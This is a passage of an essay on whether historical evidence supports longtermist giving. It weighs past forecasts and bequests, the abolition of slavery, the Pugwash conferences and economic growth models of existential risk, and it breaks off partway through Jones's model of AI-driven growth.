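In a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, the researcher Carl Shulman considers what a longtermist would have done in 500 CE. Modern knowledge would give this person the unfair advantage of hindsight. To estimate how well a strategy would have performed, Shulman proposes making the smallest change to the past that would have led somebody to try it. In practice, that means changing the person's motive but not their knowledge.

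Branwen's story is only half fair by this rule. The Englishman focuses on the Devil because of the beliefs of 1500, but the better option comes from Branwen, who knows that the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions are coming. For a fair comparison, the Englishman would need some reason in 1500 to expect science and investment to turn out so well.

Shulman thinks that people had reasons of this kind for thousands of years. Technology changed slowly and historical knowledge was often poor, so nobody could easily have seen how far living standards might rise. But local innovations spread and lasted. The Romans, for example, saw crops from other parts of the world permanently improve their farming. A longtermist who noticed this could have generalised from it, and even a very uncertain estimate would have suggested that innovation had great promise. Shulman's numerical estimates put the long-run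 effects of innovation far above those of saving lives directly.

The historian Bret Devereaux gives a reason for doubt in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). The economist Thomas Malthus could look back no further than the Romans, so farming societies like his own seemed to him to have existed forever. The Romans had the same impression. Devereaux says we can see what came before and after such societies because we were lucky in when we were born, not because we are smarter.

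These two views are compatible. An ancient altruist could see that a better crop would still be feeding people in 300 years without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution. So support for practical innovation passes the fair test reasonably well, at least as a way to feed later people better. The case for growth as a way to secure humanity's whole future fails it, because nobody in 500 CE could have weighed the benefits of growth against the dangers of weapons nobody had imagined.

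### How ignorant are we?

Even if most specific bets fail, as the historical test suggests, whether to make them depends on how much good the successes do and how much harm the failures do. For example, a specific bet might do 1,000 times as much good as broad spending if it succeeded. If failed bets do no harm, such bets are worth making when more than one in 1,000 succeeds. If each failure does as much harm as broad spending would have done good, about two in 1,000 must succeed. But if failures do as much harm as successes do good, more than half must succeed. Tomasik concedes that a reasonably precise guess about the future would give an altruist great leverage, so the dispute is mainly about how often such guesses are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones do.

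Tomasik also suggests a rough way to allow for considerations that nobody has thought of yet, which is to score each past discovery by how much it changed the conclusion and treat the next one as a random draw from the same distribution. In an invented example about donating blood, the scores are 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1. Their average is 1, with a standard error of 2.6, so the scores only slightly favour giving blood. Nearly every consideration counts against starting fights with strangers, and the next one probably will too. Magnus Vinding, another writer on ethics, objected that future discoveries may overturn the values behind the scores, and that discoveries depend on each other in complicated ways.

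Still, under the model, we seem to be more ignorant about some questions than others. For someone who expects the future to be good on the whole, most considerations count against human extinction, while those about faster growth alternate between favoring it and opposing it.

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, Ord challenges the comparison with earlier centuries. Most of the existential risk we face now comes from technologies that people have developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. Work aimed at those technologies should therefore achieve much more than similar efforts could have in the past. The Englishman of 1500 couldn't have done such work because the technologies didn't exist yet.

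This reply works best for nuclear weapons, since anyone can check that they exist. It is less decisive for dangers that are partly still to come. The Englishman also thought he had good evidence, and he too would have said that this time the threat was real. Someone who worries about an engineered pandemic needs a better kind of evidence than he had, such as repeatable experiments. The altruist of 1960 is a further reason for caution, having chosen the wrong target despite living in Ord's new era and knowing the right physics.

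But near-term technology risks don't require anyone to see centuries ahead. Tomasik doubts guesses about what will happen more than a few decades out, so the relevant test would use altruists from a few decades ago. One real example is Smart, who in 1973 mentioned both nuclear war and a machine more intelligent than any human that could design a still more intelligent one. He listed the machine among the innovations that might pose dramatic problems for moralists, though he was thinking about how we should treat it, not about losing control of it. Still, nuclear war and superintelligent machines remain among longtermists' main concerns more than 50 years later.

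Choosing the right topic wouldn't have been enough. A donor in 1973 who wanted to make such machines safe would have had a good idea of the goal but no idea of the design, like the reader who wanted telephones. Safety researchers today have real AI systems to study. On this evidence, the case for targeted work depends on how close a technology is, so it can be weak for a century and then become strong within a few years. We would need separate evidence to tell whether our own time is unusual in this way.

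### Neglected work, then and now

Ord's other reply is that targeted work is far more neglected, since broad work already gets tens of thousands of times more funding. Suppose the ratio is 20,000, and assume as before that a problem with ten times the resources is ten times harder to advance. Suppose also that the donor concludes from the historical test that doubling all broad work would do 100 times as much for the far future as doubling all targeted work. An extra dollar would still do 200 times as much good in targeted work. To change the donor's mind, the test would have to show that doubling broad work does more than 20,000 times as much good, and a few stories about people in 1500 aren't precise enough to show that.

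Ord's reply is weaker against Tomasik, who thinks that many specific projects have an expected value near zero. If the possible good and harm cancel exactly, multiplying by 20,000 makes no difference. But they have to cancel almost exactly for the reply to fail. Suppose each unit of broad progress does one unit of good for certain, while each unit of targeted progress has a 50.1% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49.9% chance of doing one unit of harm. Each unit of targeted progress is then worth only 0.002 units of good on average, 500 times less than a unit of broad progress. With a funding gap of 20,000 to one, an extra dollar for targeted work still does 40 times as much expected good.

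The donor could also look for broad work that few people fund. The 20,000 figure lumps together everything from primary schools to police forces. Some of Tomasik's favourite causes, such as philosophical reflection, get a tiny share of that money, so Ord's comparison counts much less against them.

Neglectedness also helps explain why innovation looks like a good choice for past altruists. Shulman points out that in ancient times almost nobody was paid to develop new technology, so one more person working on it could have made a large difference. Governments and companies now spend trillions of dollars a year on research, so someone who backed innovation in 500 CE because it was neglected would need a different reason to back it today.

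### Would past longtermists endorse today's priorities?

We can also apply the historical test by asking whether longtermists from earlier centuries would approve of our donor's shortlist. The answer depends on how much we assume they know.

Given their own beliefs, most altruists in the past would not have had reason to focus on preventing extinction. The show notes to *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities of all*, an 80,000 Hours interview with a historian of ideas about extinction, describe a longtermist in the seventeenth century as surrounded by people who thought extinction was literally impossible. Naturalists had not yet established that any species had died out. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, admits that he found this suspiciously convenient at first, because it easily explained why earlier generations hadn't shared his concern. The number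 of quotations in Moynihan's book eventually convinced him.

Belief in the Apocalypse also differed from concern about extinction. For a devout Christian, the Last Judgement would complete God's plan, and the right response was to save souls before it came. That donor would probably have rejected AI safety, and would have seen little point in raising birth rates or economic growth except to produce more believers. By 1973 the answer had partly changed, since Smart thought that the risk of nuclear extinction could outweigh everything else in a statesman's decision. Most of the earlier disagreement rests on factual beliefs that people have since abandoned, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt either of our donor's options.

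Suppose instead that we tell the past longtermists everything we know, including what we know about fossils, vaccines, hydrogen bombs and the last few centuries of growth. Many would then probably agree that extinction is possible and that both slow forces and new technologies matter. But they would also disagree about the same things we do. Some would point to how much growth has achieved since 1500, and others to the atom bomb, which came less than 450 years after Dürer's woodcut. Their approval would add little to our evidence, because they would be relying on the same evidence. They might also keep their old values, as a theologian could learn nuclear physics and still care most about souls.

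The remaining possibility is to judge past altruists by their method. We imagine them comparing problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, using only the facts of their own time, and see what they choose. An EA Forum discussion, *What would an entity with GiveWell's decision-making process have recommended in the past?*, tries this with GiveWell, which recommends charities on strong evidence of cost-effectiveness. One participant pointed out that nobody would have had evidence beforehand that the movement to abolish slavery would work. Another, citing the common criticism that effective altruists prefer incremental improvements to systemic change, worried that a GiveWell of 1800 would have promoted better farming instead of abolition. A third replied that this might not have been such a bad choice, since famines seem to have killed millions in an average decade of the nineteenth century.

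The group might instead have bought people out of slavery. A contributor calculated that a quarter of GiveWell's 2020 donations, adjusted for prices, would have freed about 2,000 people a year in the 1850s, or about half a percent of the enslaved people in the United States over the decade. Someone else pointed out that buying people's freedom while the slave trade continued would have encouraged traders to enslave more people.

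The method might have done worse with science. One participant quotes the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who finds it hard to see how writing a treatise on human nature, as David Hume did, would have scored well in effective altruists' terms. Another participant thought Isaac Newton was a better example. Newton worked on physics and mathematics, studied the Bible, practised alchemy and managed the country's money. Given what people believed then, a comparison by scale, neglectedness and tractability might have ranked Bible study, alchemy and managing the country's money above studying how the planets move.

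So a past longtermist who trusted the method would have chosen different causes from ours, but could consistently endorse our choices, because the method gives different results when the facts change. Innovation might have scored best in 500 CE, famine relief in 1800, and AI safety or pandemic prevention now. Newton's case is a reason for our donor not to rely on the method completely. Even if AI safety scores best, the donor should probably give some money to able people whose work scores badly.

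## The record of people who planned for posterity

People have tried to foresee or influence the distant future. Some forecast slow pressures such as population growth, and others tried to bind or benefit later generations. After 1945, a few tried to stop one technology from ending human history.

### Forecasts of scarcity

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus set out to refute William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected society to keep improving. He argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while food grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4). If population doubled every 25 years, after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and only ten times as much food. He thought hunger, disease and late marriage would prevent this by holding the population down, and that most people would stay poor. He opposed England's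 system of poor relief because he thought it encouraged the poor to have children they couldn't feed.

As ACOUP points out, Malthus's conclusion is inescapable if his premises hold, but they soon stopped holding. By 2023, when the 225 years ended, the world's population had grown about eightfold and food production had grown even faster. Malthus had also assumed that more food would mean more children, but birth rates fell as countries got richer.

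The economist William Stanley Jevons worried about coal, partly because he wanted to make his name with a popular subject. Britain was burning about 93 million tons a year in 1865, and coal supplied nearly all its energy. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons warned that fuel might become expensive, not that the mines would ever be empty. He expected rising mining costs to reduce output within a century at most, and Britain to lose its industrial lead. The book sold slowly until politicians took it up. socialscience.international's *When John Stuart Mill Cited William Stanley Jevons* describes a speech of April 1866 in which Mill told the House of Commons that his own generation, and perhaps the next one or two, could pay off the national debt more easily than their descendants.

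British coal output peaked in 1913, well within Jevons's hundred years. But Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) recounts that the decline did less damage than he expected. Britain switched to oil, gas and imported fuel, and kept getting richer. The Spectator had partly anticipated this in June 1866, when it accepted that politicians might legislate for their grandchildren but not for people a thousand years away, since science might only be getting started. Mill's proposal to pay down the national debt was still sensible, because a smaller debt helps later generations whether or not coal runs short. But the benefits didn't last, because Britain paid off only some of the debt and then borrowed about ten times the remainder to fight the First World War.

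Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, revived Malthus's fear in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In a television interview around that time, he said that the planet's capacity to support humanity would break down within 15 years. Famines on that scale never came, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests in the Green Revolution, which the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations helped to fund. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich's deadline with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. The comparison is a fair reminder that confident predictions of doom can be badly wrong, but Ehrlich's mistake about food isn't evidence of how AI systems will behave.

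Some governments acted on the same fear. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure from officials. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980, reportedly because of worries about natural resources. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) considers this policy in a search for past attempts to influence events decades ahead. By its figures, Chinese women averaged 5.9 children in 1970, 2.63 in 1980 and 1.63 later on. About three-quarters of the fall therefore came before the one-child policy, during a campaign for later marriage and fewer births. The policy led to human rights abuses, and because many parents wanted sons, it left a generation of men with too few women to marry. Sinick guessed that it had done more harm than good.

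The fear has since reversed. China's population is now shrinking, and its government pays parents to have children. A donor in 1970 who thought population was the most important structural force would have worked on an issue our donor is considering today, but pushed in the opposite direction. Lower birth rates may well have been good for people in 1970, but a donor who wants to help people 10,000 years from now has to choose a direction that stays right for much longer than 50 years.

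*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a think tank, often appears in the same list of failed prophecies. Sinick at first assumed it belonged there. Its authors were all about 31 or younger, and they seemed to have missed the obvious point that people can substitute other resources for scarce ones. Sinick told Muehlhauser that the investigation was complete.

Then Sinick read most of the book and was impressed by how careful it was. Its central claim was that if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100. It also discussed substitution at length, arguing that even with unlimited resources, pollution would keep growing, and that each further cut in pollution would cost more than the last. The forecast hasn't failed, since 2100 is more than 70 years away. Matching the data so far, as some of its defenders say it has, would be only weak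 support for it, because most models do well in their early years.

A forecaster can also get the science right and still misjudge whether the result is good. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and came within about 2°C of modern estimates. But he thought the warming would benefit people, and anyone who had acted on that view by burning extra coal for the sake of posterity would have done harm.

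### Gifts and rules for later generations

Benjamin Franklin relied on compound interest when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married craftsmen. Two friends had lent him the money to start out as a printer, and he wrote in his will, "I wish to be useful even after my death" (quoted in Billy Penn, 2023). Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* describes the plan for Boston. Franklin expected the £1,000 to grow to £131,000 in 100 years, which is a return of 5% a year. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century, growing it to £4,061,000. The city and state would share that sum, and Franklin planned no further, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

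Franklin's funds for Boston and Philadelphia both lasted the full 200 years. In 1990 Boston's held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. BenefitsPRO (2017) calculates that Boston missed Franklin's target by nearly 33% and Philadelphia by almost 70%, and inflation had made each dollar worth much less.

Franklin's heirs sued over the Boston fund in 1891 and lost, and a court later ruled that the aldermen running it had no authority over it. The technical school that the first payout was supposed to build didn't open until 1908. Later managers also shifted the money away from craftsmen. According to Mental Floss, more than 7,000 medical students borrowed from the Boston fund between 1960 and 1990. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* says that $850,000 from the Philadelphia fund went towards an expansion of its science museum, including an IMAX theatre.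 Franklin's gifts, which totaled about $9,000, were useful after his death but probably didn't change the course of either city.

The US Constitution, which Franklin signed, had far larger effects. Its preamble names "our Posterity" among those whose liberty it should secure. It has lasted partly because it is so hard to amend, but rules that are hard to change also preserve mistakes, and the delegates protected slavery in this way. One clause barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and another ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. Abraham Lincoln reportedly urged Congress to pass the Thirteenth Amendment partly for the sake of "unborn millions to come". The amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the difficulty of amending the Constitution now protects abolition.

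Communist revolutionaries relied on Karl Marx's theory that societies pass through stages and that a classless society would follow capitalism. Many accepted a long and bloody transition because they expected such a good result. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* judges communism a total failure that plausibly killed nearly 100 million people. When a plan does such great harm before any benefit arrives, the forecast of that benefit has to be very accurate, which is why Smart rejected such sacrifices.

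### The abolition of slavery

Marx also saw slavery as a stage of economic development that advanced societies would outgrow. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of British abolitionism whose work MacAskill relies on in *What We Owe The Future*, disagrees. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes that ended slavery were "not only not inevitable, but they were actually very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he said only that the modern consensus against slavery wasn't inevitable.

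In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abandoned the slave trade, and later slavery, because they no longer suited its economy. Many economic historians who checked the figures concluded that British slavery would have thrived if the trade had continued. The campaign against the trade began when the trade was at its height, and Brown can't think of any slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. Brown also rejects the idea that people turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery.

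Many people already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. Brown compares them to people today who know that farming animals is cruel and still eat meat. The American Revolution made slavery a political issue because Britons and Americans began to blame each other for it. Quakers did much of the organising, and Thomas Clarkson, a man in his twenties who hoped to make his name, became the movement's most important figure in England. The campaigners founded their society in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain used its power to make other countries follow. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without that pressure.

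Nobody can test whether slavery would have ended without the abolitionist campaign. Abolitionism and the Industrial Revolution arose in the same country at about the same time, and Brown admits that historians haven't settled how the two were connected. If slavery would have ended a century later anyway, the campaign was what Ord calls an advancement rather than a permanent gain, though it would still have spared millions of people from slavery.

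Most of the campaigners also forecast wrongly, expecting slavery to decline once the trade had ended. When it didn't, they pressed first for milder treatment and then for emancipation, which Parliament approved in 1833. They could change course because they were alive to see the results, whereas Franklin could only leave instructions. Their success also shows that changing a structure as old as recorded history doesn't always require slow, broad work, since they spent 20 years trying to pass one law.

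### How extinction became thinkable

None of these people was trying to prevent human extinction, which most earlier generations thought impossible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan traces that belief to the principle of plenitude, the idea that whatever can happen will happen, and will keep happening over infinite time. Aristotle reasoned that if a species could vanish for good, it would already have vanished.

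The Roman poet Lucretius can sound more modern, because he thought that the world would one day fall apart and that some monstrous creatures had already died out. But he also denied that there could ever be a "final instance of a dying kind", and believed that other worlds had peoples of their own. In his view, if humans disappeared from the Earth, they would eventually return or carry on somewhere else.

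Geology helped to end this belief. In the nineteenth century, evidence spread that the Earth had existed for a long time without complex life. Intelligence therefore seemed new here, and might not yet have achieved all it could. Moynihan calls Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) the first novel about human extinction in the modern sense. According to *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, by the 1920s a pandemic, a world war and new technology had convinced much of the public that humanity might soon die out.

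Moynihan's evidence comes mainly from Western writers whose work survived. If he is right, people have had only about 200 years to plan against extinction, and for most of that time they had no specific weapon to plan against. The lack of earlier successes is therefore weak evidence about whether such planning works.

### The scientists and the bomb

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers, warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". It said the world might recover within a few centuries if a war killed everyone in London, New York and Moscow, but that fallout was the greater danger. Its evidence included a recent American test at Bikini Atoll, whose radioactive dust had fallen on Japanese fishermen.

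The Russell-Einstein Manifesto called for the abolition of war itself. Its signatories expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as a war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, so they welcomed arms agreements only as a first step. Wars continued, but the movement that grew out of the manifesto had more success with arms agreements. From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for informal talks on disarmament.

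Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that people closely involved in the negotiations directly credited the Pugwash conferences with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Mikhail Gorbachev also told the physicist Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. The conferences cost very little. The American group wanted $50,000 for 1963, which Karnofsky puts at less than half a million of today's dollars, and in most years it managed on about half that.

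It is hard to say how much would have happened anyway. A 1972 Soviet memo, which appears in slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, traces six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. But the memo comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, who had good reason to overstate Pugwash's influence. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that this influence is hard to study because the meetings were private. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, so protests over fallout may deserve much of the credit for the test ban. The missile defence treaty also lapsed when the United States withdrew in 2002. Still, even a small share of the credit for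 either treaty would be an excellent return on so little money.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener was in a harder position than the Pugwash scientists, who were dealing with a weapon that already existed and a few governments that controlled it and could sign treaties within years. In 1960 Wiener warned that people might give machines badly chosen instructions, which the machines would carry out too fast for anyone to stop them. This is now a central worry in AI safety, but nobody had built such a machine at the time, and Sinick found no later writing by Wiener on the subject. Wiener did campaign about automation, and in the late 1940s he tried to enlist union leaders against it. He expected automation to cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression, but no such crisis came in his lifetime.

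### The base-rate argument

*The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* argues that it's easy to find longtermists in the past but hard to find successful ones. The post dismisses Franklin's bequest as negligible compared with the other things he did. Perpetual foundations, which spend slowly enough to last forever, can drift away from their founders' goals, as the Ford Foundation did within a few decades. Religions are the main exception, having shaped people's values for centuries or longer.

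According to the post, the people who made their descendants better off were mostly trying to help their contemporaries, or perhaps their children and grandchildren. It recommends that we do the same and leave the more distant future to people who live closer to it. This wouldn't rule out work on AI or pandemics, because both threaten people alive today.

Readers replied that the examples were hand-picked. One listed successes the post had left out, including the US Constitution, the abolition of slavery and efforts to prevent nuclear war. President Kennedy called for "peace for all time" before the 1963 test ban, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

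Others doubted that the failures were examples of longtermism. Most communist revolutionaries expected results within a generation or two. If they count, so should the people who widened the right to vote or weakened monarchies, and much of what they did went well. But excluding people with short horizons also removes several successes. Abolitionists were mainly concerned with people enslaved in their own time, and the 1955 manifesto appealed to its readers' fears for themselves, their children and their grandchildren. Of all these people, Franklin comes closest to a modern longtermist, since he set money aside for strangers 200 years in the future.

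The post also doesn't compare results with effort. One commenter guessed that people with nearer-term aims had produced more than 99% of the improvements in the world, but had also made more than 99.9% of the effort. If those figures were exact, long-term work would have produced 1% of the improvements with 0.1% of the effort, about ten times as much per unit of effort as nearer-term work. But if the nearer-term share of improvements were 99.99%, long-term work would have produced only about a tenth as much per unit. Nobody knows these percentages precisely enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

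A few failures aren't much evidence either if successes are rare but huge. The same commenter said that people who favour perpetual foundations often expect 90% or even 99% of them to achieve next to nothing. If one in 100 succeeded, six foundations picked at random would all fail 94% of the time. Another reader found this too convenient, because investors tolerate failed start-ups after seeing others succeed enormously, but nobody in the discussion named a perpetual foundation that had made up for the rest. That objection seems right to me about the foundations, but it doesn't apply to the nuclear treaties or the Constitution.

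### What a fair sample would need

Both sides chose cases they had already heard of. People remember Ehrlich because he was so wrong, and the Constitution because it lasted. A fair sample would have to start from a list made without knowing the outcomes, such as every charitable trust founded in one city over 50 years, or every book from one decade that warned of a danger at least 30 years away. A commenter on the post suggested scoring party manifestos by how much attention they paid to the long-term future, then checking how the parties did in office.

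Researchers would need to record each project's aim, cost and forecast, and decide what would count as success, before looking at the results. They would also need to compare each project with one of similar size and date that had a shorter-term aim. Franklin's trust, for example, could be compared with another £1,000 bequest that a city spent on its poor straight away. Researchers would have to count harm as well, or they could rate a population programme a success for lowering birth rates by force.

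The sample would also have to be large. If one project in 100 succeeds, researchers would need about 300 projects to have a 95% chance of including at least one success. To compare work on structural forces with work on technologies, they would need several hundred of each. They couldn't save time by judging projects by reputation, since Sinick judged *The Limits to Growth* that way and got it wrong.

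## Economic growth: historical estimates and models of risk

Of the structural forces, economic growth is perhaps the one our donor has most reason to fund, because small differences in growth rates compound. Over a century, incomes rise to 2.7 times their starting level at 1% annual growth and to 7.2 times at 2%. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Tyler Cowen argues that societies should put sustained growth ahead of nearly every other goal except respect for human rights.

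That covers only one century. Our donor cares about people 10,000 years from now, so they need to know whether the benefits of growth last that long and whether faster growth makes extinction more likely.

### People, ideas and output

Economists explain long-run growth mainly by new ideas. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. If a farmer works out a better way to store grain, a million others can copy it, and the discovery takes no more work than if only ten did. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

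Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Malthus's assumption that the available technology limits how many people can live. The simplest version of the model has three equations:

- Output: Y = A × p<sup>α</sup> × T<sup>1−α</sup>
- Ideas: growth rate of A = g × p
- Population: growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

A is the level of technology, p is the number of people, T is the amount of land, and g is how productive each person is at research. Because α is less than one, adding people to the same land lowers output per person. Population therefore grows only as fast as better technology allows. Together, the last two equations imply that a population twice as large should grow twice as fast.

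The historical estimates roughly fit the model. Between 10,000 BC and 1900, population rose about 400-fold, from about 4 million to 1.6 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 185-fold, from 0.0045% to 0.83%. After 1960, however, the growth rate fell while population kept rising. Kremer accounts for this in a fuller version of the model, in which people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

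Ancient population figures are rough, but other evidence comes from regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had ocean-going ships, the Americas had cities and calendars, and Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmania had simpler technology still, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The regions' order by technology matches their order by land area and starting population. But five regions is a very small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could farm.

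Kremer's simplest model also implies that growth in technology should keep speeding up as population rises, which didn't happen after the Second World War. The economist Charles Jones proposed a variant in which new ideas can get harder to find:

Yearly increase in A = g × p × A<sup>φ</sup>, with φ less than 1

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at n / (1 − φ). For example, if φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If their number stops growing, technological growth slows towards zero, which is one reason to worry about a shrinking population.

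Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, gathered evidence for this from areas such as crop yields and computer hardware. According to Reflective Disequilibrium's summary, research effort rose exponentially while productivity grew at similar or declining rates. If they are right, hiring 10% more researchers would raise the growth rate only temporarily, though technology would stay permanently ahead of where it would have been. Sustaining Cowen's extra percentage point for a whole century would require repeated increases of this kind.

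### What an innovator could do 10,000 years ago

Carl Shulman used the same link between people and ideas to estimate how much good ancient altruists could have done. In the first of two 2018 posts on Reflective Disequilibrium, he supposes that someone saved a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when about seven million people were alive. Because famines were common, he assumes the child lived only 20 more years.

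During the child's 20 years of life, the world had one extra person in seven million to produce and invent things. Shulman reduces the child's contribution to progress to one part in ten million, because the child would have had to share land and other resources. Over 20 years, that comes to 1/500,000 of a year, so every later stage of history arrived about a minute sooner. An extra minute with seven billion people alive adds up to 14,000 years of life, or 700 times the 20 years the child lived.

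In his second post, Shulman considers what would have happened if the altruist had supported an innovator instead. He suggests that someone working on innovation today contributes about ten times as much to technology as the average person, and he multiplies this by another 100 because such work was so neglected in ancient times. By this estimate, the innovator contributes 1,000 times as much as the child, which implies about 14 million years of life.

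Both factors are guesses. Shulman suggests that ancient societies may have spent 1/50,000 of their output on something like research, compared with about 1/50 today. If each doubling of research spending adds the same benefit, that gap alone would justify a factor of 1,000 rather than 100. On the other hand, supporting a scholar or craftsman cost more than feeding a poor person, though Shulman doubts the difference mattered much. The 20 years and the one part in ten million are also rough. Large errors in these numbers would change the figure of 14 million, but innovation could still have done more good than saving lives.

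The advantage is much smaller today. Research is no longer as neglected, which removes the extra factor of 100 and leaves the innovator only about ten times ahead. Saving a life also has less effect on later population. The 700-fold multiplier came almost entirely from the thousandfold rise in population over the following 10,000 years. If population stays near its present size, speeding up progress will make people richer sooner but add hardly any lives.

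Shulman does give one reason for our donor to keep considering growth. More output helps people produce still more output, so the effects of a small boost can continue without anyone protecting them. Attempts to shape a culture are more likely to fade. For example, founding a religion can have a vast and lasting effect, but the overwhelming majority of religions die out.

### Why 2% growth cannot last

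If the world economy grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10<sup>86</sup> times as large as it is now. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy a million times the size of today's, and so growth has to slow long before then.

Suppose incomes can rise to 100 times their present level and no further. People reach that limit in about 233 years at 2% growth and in about 463 years at 1%. The faster growth, an advancement in Ord's terms, does a lot of good in the meantime, and around year 233 it makes people about ten times as rich as they would otherwise have been. After year 463 it makes no difference, and more than 95% of our donor's 10,000 years are still to come.

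Growth probably affects the long run mainly by changing humanity's chances of surviving to reach the plateau and stay there, unless it also raises the plateau, as settling space sooner might. Economists have tried to model whether growth raises or lowers those chances.

### How getting richer could make us safer

Cowen has also promoted an argument that growth reduces existential risk. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that people value their lives more as they get richer and so spend more on safety. In his account, faster growth raises the danger at first but makes the safer period arrive sooner.

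*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model that has no safety policy and in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e<sup>−X</sup>, where X is the sum of all the yearly risks. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, X reaches 10 after 10,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is about one in 22,000. Humanity can have a long future only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero.

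If the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls as technology advances, faster growth means spending fewer years at each dangerous level of technology. If the risk never falls, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows. On these assumptions, faster growth can't reduce the chance of long-term survival, but stopping growth permanently would make catastrophe certain, because the world would face today's level of risk forever.

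The model gives no reason to expect the risk to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption for safety:

- Consumption: C = A × x
- Yearly risk: δ = δ̄ × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

A is now the most that people could consume, x is the share they actually consume, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. The exponents, which are unrelated to those in Kremer's model, measure how strongly technology raises risk (α) and how strongly giving up consumption lowers it (β). β is assumed to be larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all its new wealth on safety would become safer.

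The result also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable if γ is 1, and a quarter as valuable if γ is 2. If γ is greater than 1, a rich enough society gains so little from further consumption that it gives up more and more of it for safety. The yearly risk rises at first, then falls towards zero. If γ is 1 or less, society never gives up enough consumption to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

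The government in the model doesn't have to be longtermist. In the main example, the government discounts the future by 2% a year, and γ is 1.5. The yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for such an enormous change. A one-year leap would add only about 0.07 points, roughly as much as a targeted programme that cut the risk over the next decade by a tenth. Ord guessed that advancing all progress by a year might take a year's work by everyone alive, so the targeted programme would probably take far less work, assuming someone knew how to run it. The risk also declines slowly in this example. Once well past its peak, it falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes around 170 years to halve.

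In his earlier solo version of the paper, Aschenbrenner found that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research has steeply diminishing returns. In the December 2025 version of the joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high. This conclusion applies to a world that already has some dangerous technology, where stagnation is also risky.

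### How much risk is AI-driven growth worth?

Jones looks at a particular source of growth that could also kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but brings a yearly extinction risk of δ. After T years, consumption is c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup> and the chance of having survived is e<sup>−δT</sup>. Society should stop using the AI when

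v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, Jones puts v at about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000.

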